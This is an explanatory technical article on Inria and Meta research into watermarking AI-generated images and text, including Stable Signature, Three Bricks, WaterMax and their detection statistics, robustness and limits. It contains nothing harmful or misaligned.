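# Inria and Meta research on watermarking AI-generated images and text

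## What did Inria and Meta set out to do, and how does watermarking differ from other ways of tracing AI output?

A digital watermark is a mark hidden in an image, recording or text that people do not notice but a matching algorithm can detect. The word comes from papermaking in 13th-century Italy, where wires in the mould thinned the wet paper and left a mark visible against the light. Digital versions appeared in the early 1990s, when the spread of the internet made it easy to copy films, music and photographs without permission. Research slowed somewhat in the 2010s and has picked up again since 2020. In the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Pierre Fernandez (2025) attributes the revival mainly to image generators and large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Their output is often hard to tell from human work, and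 the models cost so much to build that their owners want to protect them.

Fernandez worked on that thesis from 2021, dividing his time between FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, in Paris, and Linkmedia, a team at the Rennes centre of Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Teddy Furon advised him at Inria, and Hervé Jégou and Matthijs Douze advised him at FAIR, though Jégou left about halfway through. According to Fernandez's CV, watermarking research at Meta began with his doctorate. By the time he defended the thesis in January 2025, he was already a research scientist at Meta, in a watermarking team that grew from zero to eight people within a year. Research also continues in Rennes, where Gesny, a doctoral student under Furon and Eva Giboulot, works on watermarks for image generators in Inria's ARTISHAU team.

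The two best-known results date from 2023. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) built a watermark into an image generator. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) corrected the statistics used to detect watermarked text. Two of the text paper's five authors worked for Imatag, a French watermarking company.

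Both papers acknowledge French public money from a research chair on the security of military AI. The national research agency (ANR) has a page on the chair, *Security of AI for Defense Applications* (SAIDA), which lists a grant of 590,440 euros over 48 months from August 2020, with Furon as coordinator. The project summary covers poisoned training data, stolen model parameters and adversaries who cause false alarms. It mentions watermarking as one of several older security fields whose lessons Furon wanted to apply, but does not mention tracing AI output. Linkmedia's *SAIDA* page lists Karim Tit, a co-author of the text paper, among the chair's doctoral students.

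The thesis has three aims: moderating content, tracing AI output and monitoring models. For moderation, Fernandez hid messages in images by adjusting the pixels until an existing neural network could read them. He also altered images imperceptibly before release so that copy-detection systems would recognise them more reliably. The work on tracing AI output consists of Stable Signature, Three Bricks and AudioSeal, a watermark for synthetic speech that can locate short marked passages in a longer recording. To monitor models, he and his co-authors tested whether fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on another model's watermarked text leaves a detectable trace. In some cases the trace was very clear with only 5% of the fine-tuning text watermarked. They also found a way to give each client a copy of a model with different internal numbers but identical behaviour, so that a leaked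 copy can be traced to the client who had it.

### Four ways to trace content

In a talk to French security researchers, Furon (2024) distinguished two purposes for tracing where content came from. Transparency means proving that the content is AI-generated, and traceability means finding out which user of a licensed model generated it.

Passive forensics needs no cooperation from the generator's developer. A detector searches finished content for traces that generators leave by accident, such as unusual word probabilities in a text or odd frequencies in an image. These traces vary between generators and between kinds of content. Fernandez cites a leading image detector that did no better than guessing once researchers compressed the generated images as JPEG files. All the real images in its training data had been JPEGs, so the detector had learned to treat the format as a sign that an image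 was real. He expects such detectors to get worse as generators improve. *SoK* (2024), an independent survey of watermarking research, adds that passive detectors have no theoretical guarantee on how often they flag human work, and that most of them cannot identify which model or user produced an item.

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file, with details such as who made it and when. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has proposed a standard for these records, and their cryptographic signatures make them extremely hard to forge. But they are very easy to lose, because screenshots and many re-uploads don't preserve them. Fernandez cites a 2018 Imatag study that found copyright metadata on only 3% of images on the internet. That figure is a rough guide at best, since it predates C2PA. He concludes that metadata suits people who want others to trace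 a genuine picture back to them, and that it is less useful for AI output already in circulation.

A company that runs a generator could also keep a database of fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short numerical summary of an image or recording, designed so that near-copies get nearly the same numbers. Platforms already use fingerprints to catch re-posts of known abuse imagery. For AI output, the company would have to store a fingerprint of everything it ever generated and search them all for each query. At that scale only approximate search is practical. Fingerprints are also not perfectly stable, so speeding up a recording by a quarter may change its fingerprint. Outsiders cannot check content without access to the database. If the company publishes the model for others to run, the method fails because the company never sees what they generate.

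A watermark sits in the content itself, so it can outlast a screenshot and needs no archive. Its main weakness is that only generators whose developers choose to add a watermark produce marked content, so the absence of a mark does not prove that a human made something. Checking for a mark also requires the matching detector, or someone willing to run it. Fernandez, Level and Furon, who build watermarks themselves, nonetheless called watermarking "inevitable" in their 2024 position paper, *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, because of its advantages over forensics and fingerprinting. *SoK* supports their claim about forensics. Metadata looks more like a complement than a rival, since a company can use both.

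### Where the watermark goes in

*A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by when the developer adds the mark.

In post-hoc watermarking, a separate program hides a mark in a finished image by slightly changing its pixels. The same program works on the output of any generator and on photographs.

Out-of-model watermarking happens during generation but does not change the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. For instance, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software that picks one can use a secret key to favour some over others. Tree-Ring, an image method from another research group, places a pattern in the random noise that the generator turns into a picture.

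In-model watermarking changes the weights, so that everything the model generates carries the mark with no further step.

When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, users see only the finished output and cannot skip the watermarking, wherever it takes place. Publishing the model can remove that protection. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in August 2022, came with a post-hoc watermark, but Fernandez and colleagues pointed out that anyone who ran the published code could switch it off by disabling a single line, without affecting the generator. Out-of-model watermarks have the same problem, because whoever runs the model also controls how it generates. *Stable Signature* (2023), Meta's announcement of its watermarking method, cites an estimate that models from three open-source repositories had generated more than 11 billion images.

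Stable Signature uses an in-model watermark because there is no separate step to disable. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), a later paper from Meta, also describes in-model watermarking as the better option for open-source releases. However, the developer has to train or fine-tune the model, and each copy then carries one fixed message, whereas a post-hoc program can write a different message into every image. The 2025 taxonomy therefore does not rank one approach above the other and bases the choice on the intended use.

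### What a detector decides

Some watermarks, called zero-bit, can only be present or absent. Multi-bit watermarks carry a message, a string of zeros and ones called the signature. A 48-bit signature has about 281 trillion possible values. Far fewer are usable in practice, because signatures have to stay distinguishable when a few bits are wrong, but there are still enough to give every user's copy of a model its own. This allows identification (deciding which user or model copy the content came from) as well as detection (deciding whether the content carries a watermark). It also introduces a new kind of error, the false accusation, in which the system correctly flags an image but names the wrong user.

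A multi-bit watermark can also be used simply to detect generated images. The developer chooses one fixed signature, an extractor (a neural network) reads the hidden bits back from an image, and the detector counts how many match the signature. In a conference talk, *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance*, Fernandez (2026) gives an example with 100 bits, in which 95 match for a generated image and 51 for an ordinary one. The ordinary image contains no message, but the extractor still outputs zeros and ones, and about half of them match by chance. The detector therefore needs a threshold for the share of matching bits, which the example sets at 80%.

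This is a statistical test between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, H0, is that the content carries no watermark; the alternative, H1, is that it does. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked content that the detector wrongly flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked content that it correctly flags. A higher threshold lowers both. If the bits that the extractor reads from an unwatermarked image behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least $s$ matches among $n$ bits is

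$$P(S \ge s \mid H_0) = \sum_{i=s}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \frac{1}{2^n}.$$

For 100 bits, a threshold of 60 matches would wrongly flag about 2.8% of unwatermarked images. At 70 the rate is about 4 in 100,000, and at 80 it is below one in a billion. The generated image, with its 95 matches, clears all of these thresholds, so in this example a very low FPR causes almost no missed detections. Damaged watermarked images are more likely to be missed, since their scores fall towards the threshold.

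Replacing the threshold in the same formula with a particular image's score gives that image's p-value, the probability that unwatermarked content would score at least as high. The FPR, by contrast, describes the detector as a whole. A detector that flags everything with a p-value below one in a million has an FPR of one in a million, provided the coin-toss assumption holds. The corresponding assumptions for text turned out to fail, a problem that Three Bricks addresses. The odds that an item is watermarked also depend on how common watermarked content is, so a p-value of one in a million does not mean the odds are a million to one in favour of a watermark.

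A large platform needs a detector with a very low FPR. The best passive image detector that Fernandez and colleagues knew of in 2023 caught about half of generated images at an FPR of around 1 in 100. Suppose a platform receives a billion images a day, 10 million of them AI-generated. The detector would catch about 5 million of those and wrongly flag about 9.9 million genuine images, so about two flags in three would be mistaken. At an FPR of one in a million, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a day, few enough for people to check by hand. A single false positive can also do serious harm. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a student wrongly accused of cheating in an exam.

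### Robustness and security

People usually alter AI-generated content by cropping or compressing images or rewording text, mostly without thinking about watermarks. Robustness is a watermark's ability to survive this ordinary processing. Designers have to trade it against how imperceptible the mark is and how many bits it carries. A stronger mark generally survives more but is easier to notice.

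Security is resistance to people who deliberately try to read, remove or forge the watermark. In the 2026 talk, Fernandez distinguished it from robustness on a slide, "Robustness ≠ Security", using definitions from a 2005 paper by Cayre and colleagues. JPEG compression does the same thing to every image, but an adversary can look for whatever works against a particular watermark, so a watermark that survives every crop may still be removed deliberately. Someone who can forge the watermark could also add it to a genuine photograph and pass the photograph off as AI-generated. According to Fernandez, attacks are extremely easy for someone who knows everything about the extractor, and hard but not impossible for someone who knows nothing about it. The 2024 position paper's statement that robustness "is not truly problematic" may well be right about cropping and compression, but it does not settle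 whether watermarks are secure.

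## How does Stable Signature make an image generator mark everything it produces, and how well does the mark survive?

Stable Signature works on latent diffusion models, a family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's text prompt, to produce a compressed version of the image called a latent. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the latent into pixels.

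Every image passes through the decoder, so Fernandez and colleagues changed the decoder's weights and left the rest of the generator alone. Earlier researchers had watermarked the training images or built the mark in from the start of training, and they had done so only for an older type of generator. Repeating the training for every signature would be too expensive, because training Stable Diffusion once cost about $600,000 in computing.

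### Training the extractor

The first stage produces the extractor, the network that reads the hidden bits. It follows HiDDeN, a 2018 design by Zhu and colleagues in which two networks train together. The embedder takes an image and a random 48-bit message and outputs a pattern, which the software adds to the image. To simulate an edit, the software then crops the marked image, resizes it or leaves it unchanged, and half the time it also applies JPEG compression. The extractor reads the result and outputs 48 numbers, one for each bit, and the sign of each number determines whether the bit is zero or one. Training adjusts both networks until the extractor recovers the message reliably, which took about a day on eight GPUs.

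The researchers discarded the embedder after training. Since nobody would look at its images, they left out the parts of HiDDeN's training that keep the watermark hard to see. This improved bit accuracy (the share of hidden bits that the extractor reads correctly, where guessing gives 0.5) and allowed a longer signature.

In a smaller experiment with 16-bit messages, an extractor trained without the simulated edits still worked after crops and brightness changes, but did no better than chance after JPEG compression or resizing. Training with the edits raised bit accuracy to about 0.9 for both JPEG compression and resizing.

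The trained extractor did not meet the coin-toss assumption behind the false positive formula. On ordinary images its bits were correlated, and one of them came out as 1 about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore added a correction called whitening. They ran the extractor on 10,000 ordinary photographs and measured the average of each output and the correlations between outputs. If $\mu$ is the vector of averages and $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^T$ is the covariance matrix, a fixed final layer replaces each raw output $w$ with

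$$\Lambda^{-1/2}U^T(w-\mu).$$

This centres the outputs on zero, removes the correlations between them and gives them equal spread.

Whitening helped a lot, but the bits still don't behave exactly like fair coin tosses. The most lopsided one averaged 0.68 on unwatermarked images, whereas the highest average in a simulation with fair coins was 0.52. To test whether this mattered, Fernandez and colleagues ran the extractor on 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, a public image collection, and compared the results with ten random signatures. The measured FPR matched the formula almost perfectly down to about one in a million, and below that it was slightly lower than predicted. This is good evidence for the formula, but the researchers averaged over the ten signatures, and a signature that agrees with the lopsided bits would match more unwatermarked images than the average suggests. The test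 also stopped at about one in 10 million, so any lower rate is an extrapolation.

### Fine-tuning the decoder

In the second stage, the developer chooses one fixed signature $m$ and fine-tunes a copy of the decoder to produce it. Each step starts with training images, which the model's encoder compresses into latents. The original decoder and the copy both turn these latents back into pixels, and the extractor reads a message from the copy's version. Training then reduces the loss

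$$L = L_m + \lambda L_i.$$

The message loss $L_m$ is small when the extractor's output agrees with the signature $m$. The image loss $L_i$ measures the visible difference between the two decoded versions, giving less weight to changes in areas where people are less likely to notice them. The weight $\lambda$, normally 0.2, sets the balance between the two losses. Since the extractor stays fixed, the decoder can reduce $L_m$ only by adding a pattern from which the extractor recovers $m$.

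Fine-tuning takes 100 steps with four images each, so it needs fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one GPU. A developer could prepare a separate copy for every user. This stage uses no simulated edits. The watermark's robustness comes from the extractor, because the decoder learns to produce the kind of pattern that the extractor can already read after an edit.

The developer can trade image quality for robustness by lowering $\lambda$. When it was lowered from 0.8 to 0.025, bit accuracy after a combination of edits rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but PSNR (a measure in decibels of how close two images are) fell from 31.4 to 24.6 dB. Visible flaws start to be a problem at around 25 dB.

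With the normal settings, PSNR is about 30 dB, which is low for a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues argue that this matters little, because users never see the unmarked version and only need an image without obvious flaws. They also found the difference very hard to see, because the decoder had learned to put the watermark in textured areas rather than plain backgrounds. FID, a score that compares a set of generated images with real ones, barely changed. But images with little texture are hard to watermark, and the extractor cannot read anything from a crop of blue sky, for example.

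### Setting the threshold for 48 bits

An unwatermarked image matches a 48-bit signature in 24 bits on average. By the binomial formula, the chance of at least 40 matches is 1.7 in a million, and the chance of at least 41 is 3.1 in 10 million. A developer with a single signature who wants a false positive rate of at most one in a million therefore needs a threshold of 41 matches, which tolerates up to seven wrong bits.

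Identification requires a higher threshold, because the detector compares each image with every user's signature and each comparison is another chance of an accidental match. For $N$ users and a threshold $\tau$, the overall rate is

$$\text{FPR}(\tau, N) = 1-(1-\text{FPR}(\tau))^N \approx N \cdot \text{FPR}(\tau).$$

If the threshold stayed at 41 with 1,000 users, the detector would wrongly flag about one unwatermarked image in 3,200. At 44, the chance of an accidental match with any one signature is 7.6 in 10 billion, which brings the overall rate for 1,000 users to 7.6 in 10 million. (The conference paper's formula counts only scores above the threshold. Fernandez corrected this in his thesis to scores at or above it, which agrees with the published thresholds of 41 and 44.)

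By the same calculation, 100,000 users would require at least 46 of the 48 bits to match, and ten million would require all 48. As a developer hands out more copies with different signatures, an image can therefore undergo less damage before its signature no longer meets the threshold.

### How well the mark survived in 2023

The published results date from 2023 and come from an internal Meta model with 2.2 billion parameters. The researchers chose not to test Stable Diffusion, but their model used the same encoder and decoder, so the results probably apply to it reasonably well.

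To test detection, they fine-tuned the decoder for ten random signatures and generated 1,000 images with each. They measured the true positive rate directly and calculated the false positive rate (FPR) from the formula. At an FPR of one in a billion, the detector caught 99% of unedited images. It caught 84% after a crop that kept only the central 10% of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping to half the area, raising the brightness by half and compressing as a JPEG at quality 80.

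According to Meta, Stable Signature could match the accuracy of the best passive detector at a false positive rate of one in 10 billion, versus around one in 100 for the detector. The comparison is not quite like for like, because a passive detector can also catch images from generators that have no watermark.

To test identification, Fernandez and colleagues made 1,000 copies of the model with different signatures and generated 100 images with each. They simulated more users by adding signatures that belonged to nobody. With 100,000 users and an overall false positive rate of one in a million, they traced 98% of unedited images to the right copy, but only 40% after the combined edits. The other 60% went untraced, and no image was traced to the wrong user. Wrong matches are expected to be rare at such a high threshold because two random signatures differ in about 24 places.

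The researchers suggest that even a 40% success rate could deter misuse, because someone who shares three such images has about an 80% chance of being caught. That figure is right only if the chance of detecting each image is independent of the others. Since detection depends partly on content, someone whose images all have little texture would be harder to trace.

Strong JPEG compression was one of the most damaging ordinary edits. At quality 50, bit accuracy fell to 0.88, or about 42 correct bits out of 48. On average, that is just enough for detection, but short of the 44 needed with 1,000 users. Bit accuracy was also low for inpainting, in which the generator fills in part of an existing picture. When the software pasted only the new area into the original photograph, the watermark covered 27% of the image on average, and bit accuracy was 0.89 before further editing. JPEG compression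 at quality 50 lowered it to 0.73, or about 35 bits, so the detector would probably miss most of these images.

Post-hoc watermarks gave mixed results. The table compares Stable Signature with HiDDeN and with DCT-DWT, the older method that came with the original Stable Diffusion. All figures except PSNR are bit accuracies.

| Method | PSNR | Unedited | Cropped to 10% | Brightness doubled | Combined edits |
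|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 30.0 dB | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| HiDDeN (post-hoc) | 32.0 dB | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| DCT-DWT (post-hoc) | 39.5 dB | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

HiDDeN survived editing better than Stable Signature, and its images were slightly closer to the originals by PSNR, although the researchers saw more flaws in general with methods that, like HiDDeN, add the watermark after generation. However, they had not whitened HiDDeN's extractor, so its bits were not independent and the formula could not guarantee its false positive rate. HiDDeN also took about a tenth of a second per image, while Stable Signature adds no time to generation. Based on the robustness results alone, a developer who keeps the model on its own servers has little reason to move the watermark into the decoder. The main reason to do so is to mark images from models that other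 people can download.

### Does the mark stay in an open model?

Meta announced that building the watermark into the model would prevent its removal, which is a fair description of ordinary use. Popular ways of customising a generator, such as teaching it to draw a particular person's dog, do not change the decoder. Bit accuracy was still 0.99 when the decoder's weights were rounded to 4 bits to save memory.

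Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark from a model deliberately, and found it difficult to do so without damaging the images. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, later removed it while maintaining image quality. The second result matters more, because a failed attempt shows only that one approach did not work. Stable Signature's watermark is harder to remove than Stable Diffusion's original one, but a developer who publishes a model cannot count on the watermark surviving a determined attempt to remove it.

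The extractor also has to stay private. Someone who had it could erase the watermark from an image with less visible damage, or put another user's signature on a genuine photograph and have that user blamed for it. But keeping the extractor private means outsiders cannot check an image themselves. Two users can also make identification harder by pooling their copies of the model. Fernandez and colleagues found that only the bits on which the two signatures agree then remain readable. They suggest replacing random signatures with codes designed to expose such collusion.

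### Later designs

Two later methods, one from Meta and one from Inria, address different weaknesses of Stable Signature.

*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* introduced Meta's DistSeal in January 2026. Stable Signature discards the embedder and trains the decoder to produce images whose watermark the extractor can read, without giving it watermarked images to copy. DistSeal keeps the embedder as a teacher. The embedder adds a watermark to the latent, the original decoder turns the marked latent into an image, and the new decoder learns to produce that same image from the unmarked latent. The target image in the loss is therefore watermarked, whereas Stable Signature uses a clean one.

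The researchers compared the two losses using the same embedder, extractor and decoder, with 64-bit messages. After JPEG compression, cropping and darkening together, bit accuracy was 91.3% with DistSeal and 77.7% with Stable Signature's loss at its best setting. The two were much closer after simpler edits. The 77.7% isn't comparable to the 0.92 from 2023 because the generator, edits and message length all differed.

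DistSeal can also put the watermark in the part of the model that generates the latent, and it works on generators that build an image token by token as well as on diffusion models. A watermark in the generating part fades when users fine-tune the model on their own pictures, whereas one in the decoder doesn't. The researchers still recommend marking the generating part if an unmarked decoder is already public. They acknowledge that people can remove the watermark, and that some geometric edits, which change the position or shape of the picture, remain a problem.

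The Inria method, from Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues' *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025), leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers the generator towards an image that an existing extractor will read as watermarked. At each guided step, the software estimates the finished image, runs the extractor on edited versions of that estimate, and calculates how to adjust the latent to bring the extractor's output closer to the signature. These adjustments build the watermark into the picture as it forms, slightly changing its colours and shapes.

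This helps with JPEG compression in particular. The decoder mainly adds fine detail, so Stable Signature puts most of its watermark there, where compression tends to discard it. Guidance spreads the watermark over both coarse and fine features. Gesny and colleagues compared the two methods directly on three open generators, using Stable Signature's extractor for both. At a false positive rate of one in 10 billion, averaged over unedited images and five kinds of edit, the extractor detected 98 to 99% of images watermarked with guidance and roughly half of those watermarked with Stable Signature.

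Guidance increases computing time. With one of the generators, full guidance needed 325 diffusion steps per image instead of 25. Guiding only the last 15 steps reduced the total to 130 and still gave results comparable to a post-hoc watermark. Because guidance is an out-of-model method, it suits a company that keeps its generator on its own servers, but it does not replace Stable Signature or DistSeal for open models.

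## How did "Three Bricks" make the detection of watermarked text more reliable?

A language model can watermark its text only through its choice of tokens, the words and pieces of words that it writes one at a time. In Three Bricks, Fernandez and colleagues started with two existing methods of steering that choice. They corrected the statistics of detection, measured how the watermark affects the model's accuracy, and extended the detector to identify users.

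### Two ways to steer the choice of tokens

Normally the software draws each token at random, following the model's probabilities. Both schemes use a secret key to influence the draw.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the greenlist scheme in 2023. A key selects a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, often a quarter or a half, as "green". Before the software turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, it adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, so green tokens appear more often. The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It counts the green tokens and checks whether their share of the text exceeds $\gamma$, the share expected by chance. Raising $\delta$ strengthens the watermark but also pushes the model towards words it would not normally have used.

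Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner's scheme, from the same year, replaces the random draw altogether. The key gives each token $v$ a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

$$r_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The first token scores $0.5^{1.25} \approx 0.42$ and the second $0.9^{5} \approx 0.59$, so the less likely token wins this time. Across all possible keys, though, the first token wins exactly 80% of the time. Picking the highest $r^{1/p}$ is the same as picking the lowest $-\ln(r)/p$, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p$. An event that is four times as frequent is four times as likely to come first. The scheme therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged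 on average over keys.

To detect this watermark, the software recomputes $r$ for each token in the text and adds up $-\ln(1-r)$. The terms average 1 in ordinary text and more in watermarked text, where the chosen tokens tend to have values of $r$ close to 1. The size of the increase depends on how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, it is chosen almost regardless of the key and adds hardly any evidence.

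Both schemes change the key as the text goes on. A hash function scrambles a master key together with the previous $h$ tokens to make the key for the next token, where $h$ is called the context width. The detector can rebuild each key from the master key and the text, and if someone deletes a sentence, the keys match again $h$ tokens after the cut. With $h = 0$ the key never changes, which biases the writing and makes the scheme less secure.

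### Why detectors flagged too much human text

The usual way to turn a score into a p-value (the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high) was the Z-test. For the greenlist scheme, with $S$ green tokens among $T$, it computes

$$Z = \frac{S - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

and looks up the result on a bell curve. Earlier papers had checked the false positive rate on only about 500 unwatermarked texts, far too few to say anything about a rate of one in a million. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia in several languages, cut them to 256 tokens, and tested each with ten master keys. That gave a million results for each scheme and context width.

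The detectors flagged far more human text as watermarked than the Z-test predicted. Wider contexts brought the false positive rate closer to the theory, but reliable p-values would have required $h$ well above 8, and a watermark with a context that wide does not survive editing.

Part of the problem is the bell curve, which is only an approximation and is at its worst in the far tail, where a strict detector operates. The remedy is to use the exact distribution. For the greenlist scheme this is the binomial, the same formula as for image signatures but with $\gamma$ in place of one half:

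$$P(S \ge s \mid H_0) = \sum_{i=s}^{T} \binom{T}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{T-i}.$$

For the Aaronson-Kirchner scheme, the sum of $T$ terms follows a gamma distribution, and the p-value of a score $s$ is $\Gamma(T,s)/\Gamma(T)$, where the numerator is the upper incomplete gamma function.

In a text of 256 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green, chance alone would give 64 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.93. If the detector finds 100, then $Z = 36/6.93 = 5.20$, and the Z-test gives a p-value of about 1.0 in 10 million. The exact test gives 5.0 in 10 million. The results differ because the Z-test uses a symmetrical bell curve, whereas the real distribution has a longer tail on the high side, since the count can be up to 192 above 64 but at most 64 below it. A detector set to a false positive rate of one in five million would flag this text with the Z-test but not with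 the exact test.

Even with exact tests, the measured false positive rates were too high. Both formulas assume that each token is an independent trial, and repetition breaks that assumption. When the same $h$ tokens recur, they produce the same key, so if the same token follows, it gets the same score. In a bulleted list this may happen dozens of times, and the detector counts the same chance match each time. "Three Bricks" gives the example of a Wikipedia article about *Nesothrips*, a genus of insects, in which the same few tokens keep recurring. With $h = 2$, the article had a p-value of $10^{-21}$, or one in a billion trillion, although it had no watermark.

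Fernandez and colleagues therefore scored each combination of a token and its $h$ predecessors only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had mentioned this rule but had not tested its effect. With both the exact tests and this rule, the measured false positive rates matched the theoretical ones, except at $h = 0$, where they remained slightly too high. A million results can confirm a rate of one in 100,000 fairly well but one in a million only roughly, so the guarantee for lower rates depends on the formula.

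### What the watermark costs the model

Researchers had mostly judged the quality of watermarked text by how far it departed from the model's usual output. For the second brick, Fernandez and colleagues instead tested LLaMA, Meta's openly released language model, on six standard benchmarks, two each for question answering, mathematics and programming. In these tasks, a single incorrect token can make an answer wrong. The table gives average scores in percent at $h = 1$.

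| LLaMA model | Unmarked | Aaronson-Kirchner | Greenlist ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 20.5 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 13B | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| 30B | 32.6 | 32.7 | 32.2 |

The Aaronson-Kirchner scheme made practically no difference to average scores, and the greenlist lowered them by about a point, less for the largest model. Individual results varied more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the greenlist at $h = 4$ reduced the 7B model's score from 12.8% to 9.2%, a difference of only six problems.

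The greenlist figures probably understate how much a usable watermark reduces performance. The benchmarks used $\delta = 1$, but in the paper's detection tests on chatbot answers, the detector caught only 2% of texts marked at that strength with $h = 1$. The researchers needed $\delta = 3$ to catch 77%, and they did not run the benchmarks at that setting.

### Detection with the model, and identification of users

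The third brick extends the detector in two directions. A company that still has the model can compute the probability $p$ that it gave to each token, and so knows what each $r$ should look like if the watermark is present. A token with a probability of 0.01 could hardly have won unless its $r$ was very close to 1, whereas a token with a probability of 0.99 could have won with almost any $r$. The optimal test for the Aaronson-Kirchner scheme weights the evidence accordingly:

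$$S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{p_t}-1\right)\ln r_t.$$

This test produced extremely low p-values on untouched text, but it is fragile because the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. After any alteration, the p-values rose to the level of the ordinary test or higher. The p-value also has no exact formula, only an upper bound that may be loose.

The other extension identifies the user. Fernandez and colleagues used one secret vector of numbers for everyone and shifted it by a different number of places for each user, moving numbers from the front to the back. If the vector starts 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, then the first token in the vocabulary gets 0.2 for user 0, 0.9 for user 1 and 0.5 for user 2. The detector generates the vector once for each token in the text, uses it to compute every user's score, and picks the user with the lowest p-value. Giving every user a separate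 key would be simpler, but the detector would have to run once per key, which is slow with thousands of users.

As with images, more users mean more chances of an accidental match. To keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million with 10,000 users, each comparison has to meet a threshold of about one in 10 billion. The researchers simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens, and added unused signatures as in the image tests. With 10,000 users and an overall false positive rate of one in a million, they traced 46% of texts marked with the Aaronson-Kirchner scheme and 55% of those marked with the greenlist. With ten users, the figures were 61% and 69%. They traced no text to the wrong user. Stable Signature traced 98% of unedited images with 100,000 users. These texts were also unedited, but a paragraph or two of text holds much less evidence than a picture.

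### Why a wider context is more fragile

To simulate rewording, Fernandez and colleagues gave each token a 30% chance of being replaced. The table shows the true positive rate before and after these replacements, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The greenlist scheme uses $\delta = 3$, and the Aaronson-Kirchner scheme uses a temperature of 1 (higher temperatures make the model's choices more varied).

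| Scheme | Context width $h$ | Unedited | 30% of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenlist | 0 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Greenlist | 1 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Greenlist | 4 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Aaronson-Kirchner | 0 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Aaronson-Kirchner | 1 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Aaronson-Kirchner | 4 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

A token counts as evidence only if the detector can rebuild its key, which requires the token and the $h$ tokens before it to be intact. If 70% of tokens survive, the share that still counts is $0.7^{h+1}$, which is 49% at $h = 1$ but only 17% at $h = 4$.

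A drawback of narrow contexts is that the model tends to repeat phrases. The detector scores each repeated sequence only once, which leaves about 100 tokens to score per text at $h = 0$, compared with 150 at $h = 1$ or 4. Later Meta papers mostly use a context width of 2 or 3.

### Buying evidence with computing time

These results date from 2023 and come from models that are small by today's standards. The schemes depend on the model having several plausible next tokens, which has since become a bigger difficulty because well-trained models often assign nearly all the probability to one token.

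*WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024), from Inria, gets around this by leaving the model and its sampling unchanged. The model writes several drafts as normal, and the software keeps the one that scores highest with the secret key. If the software chose only between complete texts, it would need more than 3 million drafts for a 96% chance of success at a false positive rate of one in a million. Choosing after every short chunk requires far fewer, because the gains add up. In theory, nine chunks with 15 drafts each give the same 96% chance while generating only as much text as 15 complete drafts.

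In a test on 296 news articles, book reports and stories of up to 256 tokens, WaterMax detected nearly all marked texts at a false positive rate of one in a million, with almost no measurable loss of quality. The Aaronson-Kirchner scheme came close only at high temperatures. WaterMax took about 30 minutes to generate the set on one GPU, compared with six minutes for the older schemes. None of the watermarks survived translation into another language and back.

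### Traces in models trained on marked text

A watermark can also show where a model's training data came from. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one Llama model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a greenlist watermark, and fine-tuned another on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. They fed the second model marked text it had never seen and scored the tokens it predicted. With 5% of the training data marked, the test for marked training data gave a p-value below one in 100,000. The test required access to the model's predictions. When the researchers could only read its answers, at least 10% of the data had to be marked.

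The test scores hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that scale the rule from Three Bricks was no longer enough, because the suspect model can copy marked phrases from the text that the tester feeds it. Under the original rule, models that had never trained on marked text got average p-values below $10^{-30}$. Sander and colleagues therefore also excluded any token whose preceding $h$ tokens had already appeared in the input, which raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

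Narrow contexts also help detection here. When all the training data was marked, the average p-value was about $10^{-44}$ at $h = 1$, compared with about 0.04 at $h = 4$, because short sequences recur more often in the training data and the model learns them better.

### Marking text that already exists

Both 2023 schemes can only watermark text as a model generates it. An author who wants to mark a finished book can have a language model rephrase it with the watermark switched on. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues tested this on novels, Wikipedia articles and code in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). Under ordinary sampling, the Aaronson-Kirchner scheme gave the best balance between quality and detection, ahead of several newer schemes.

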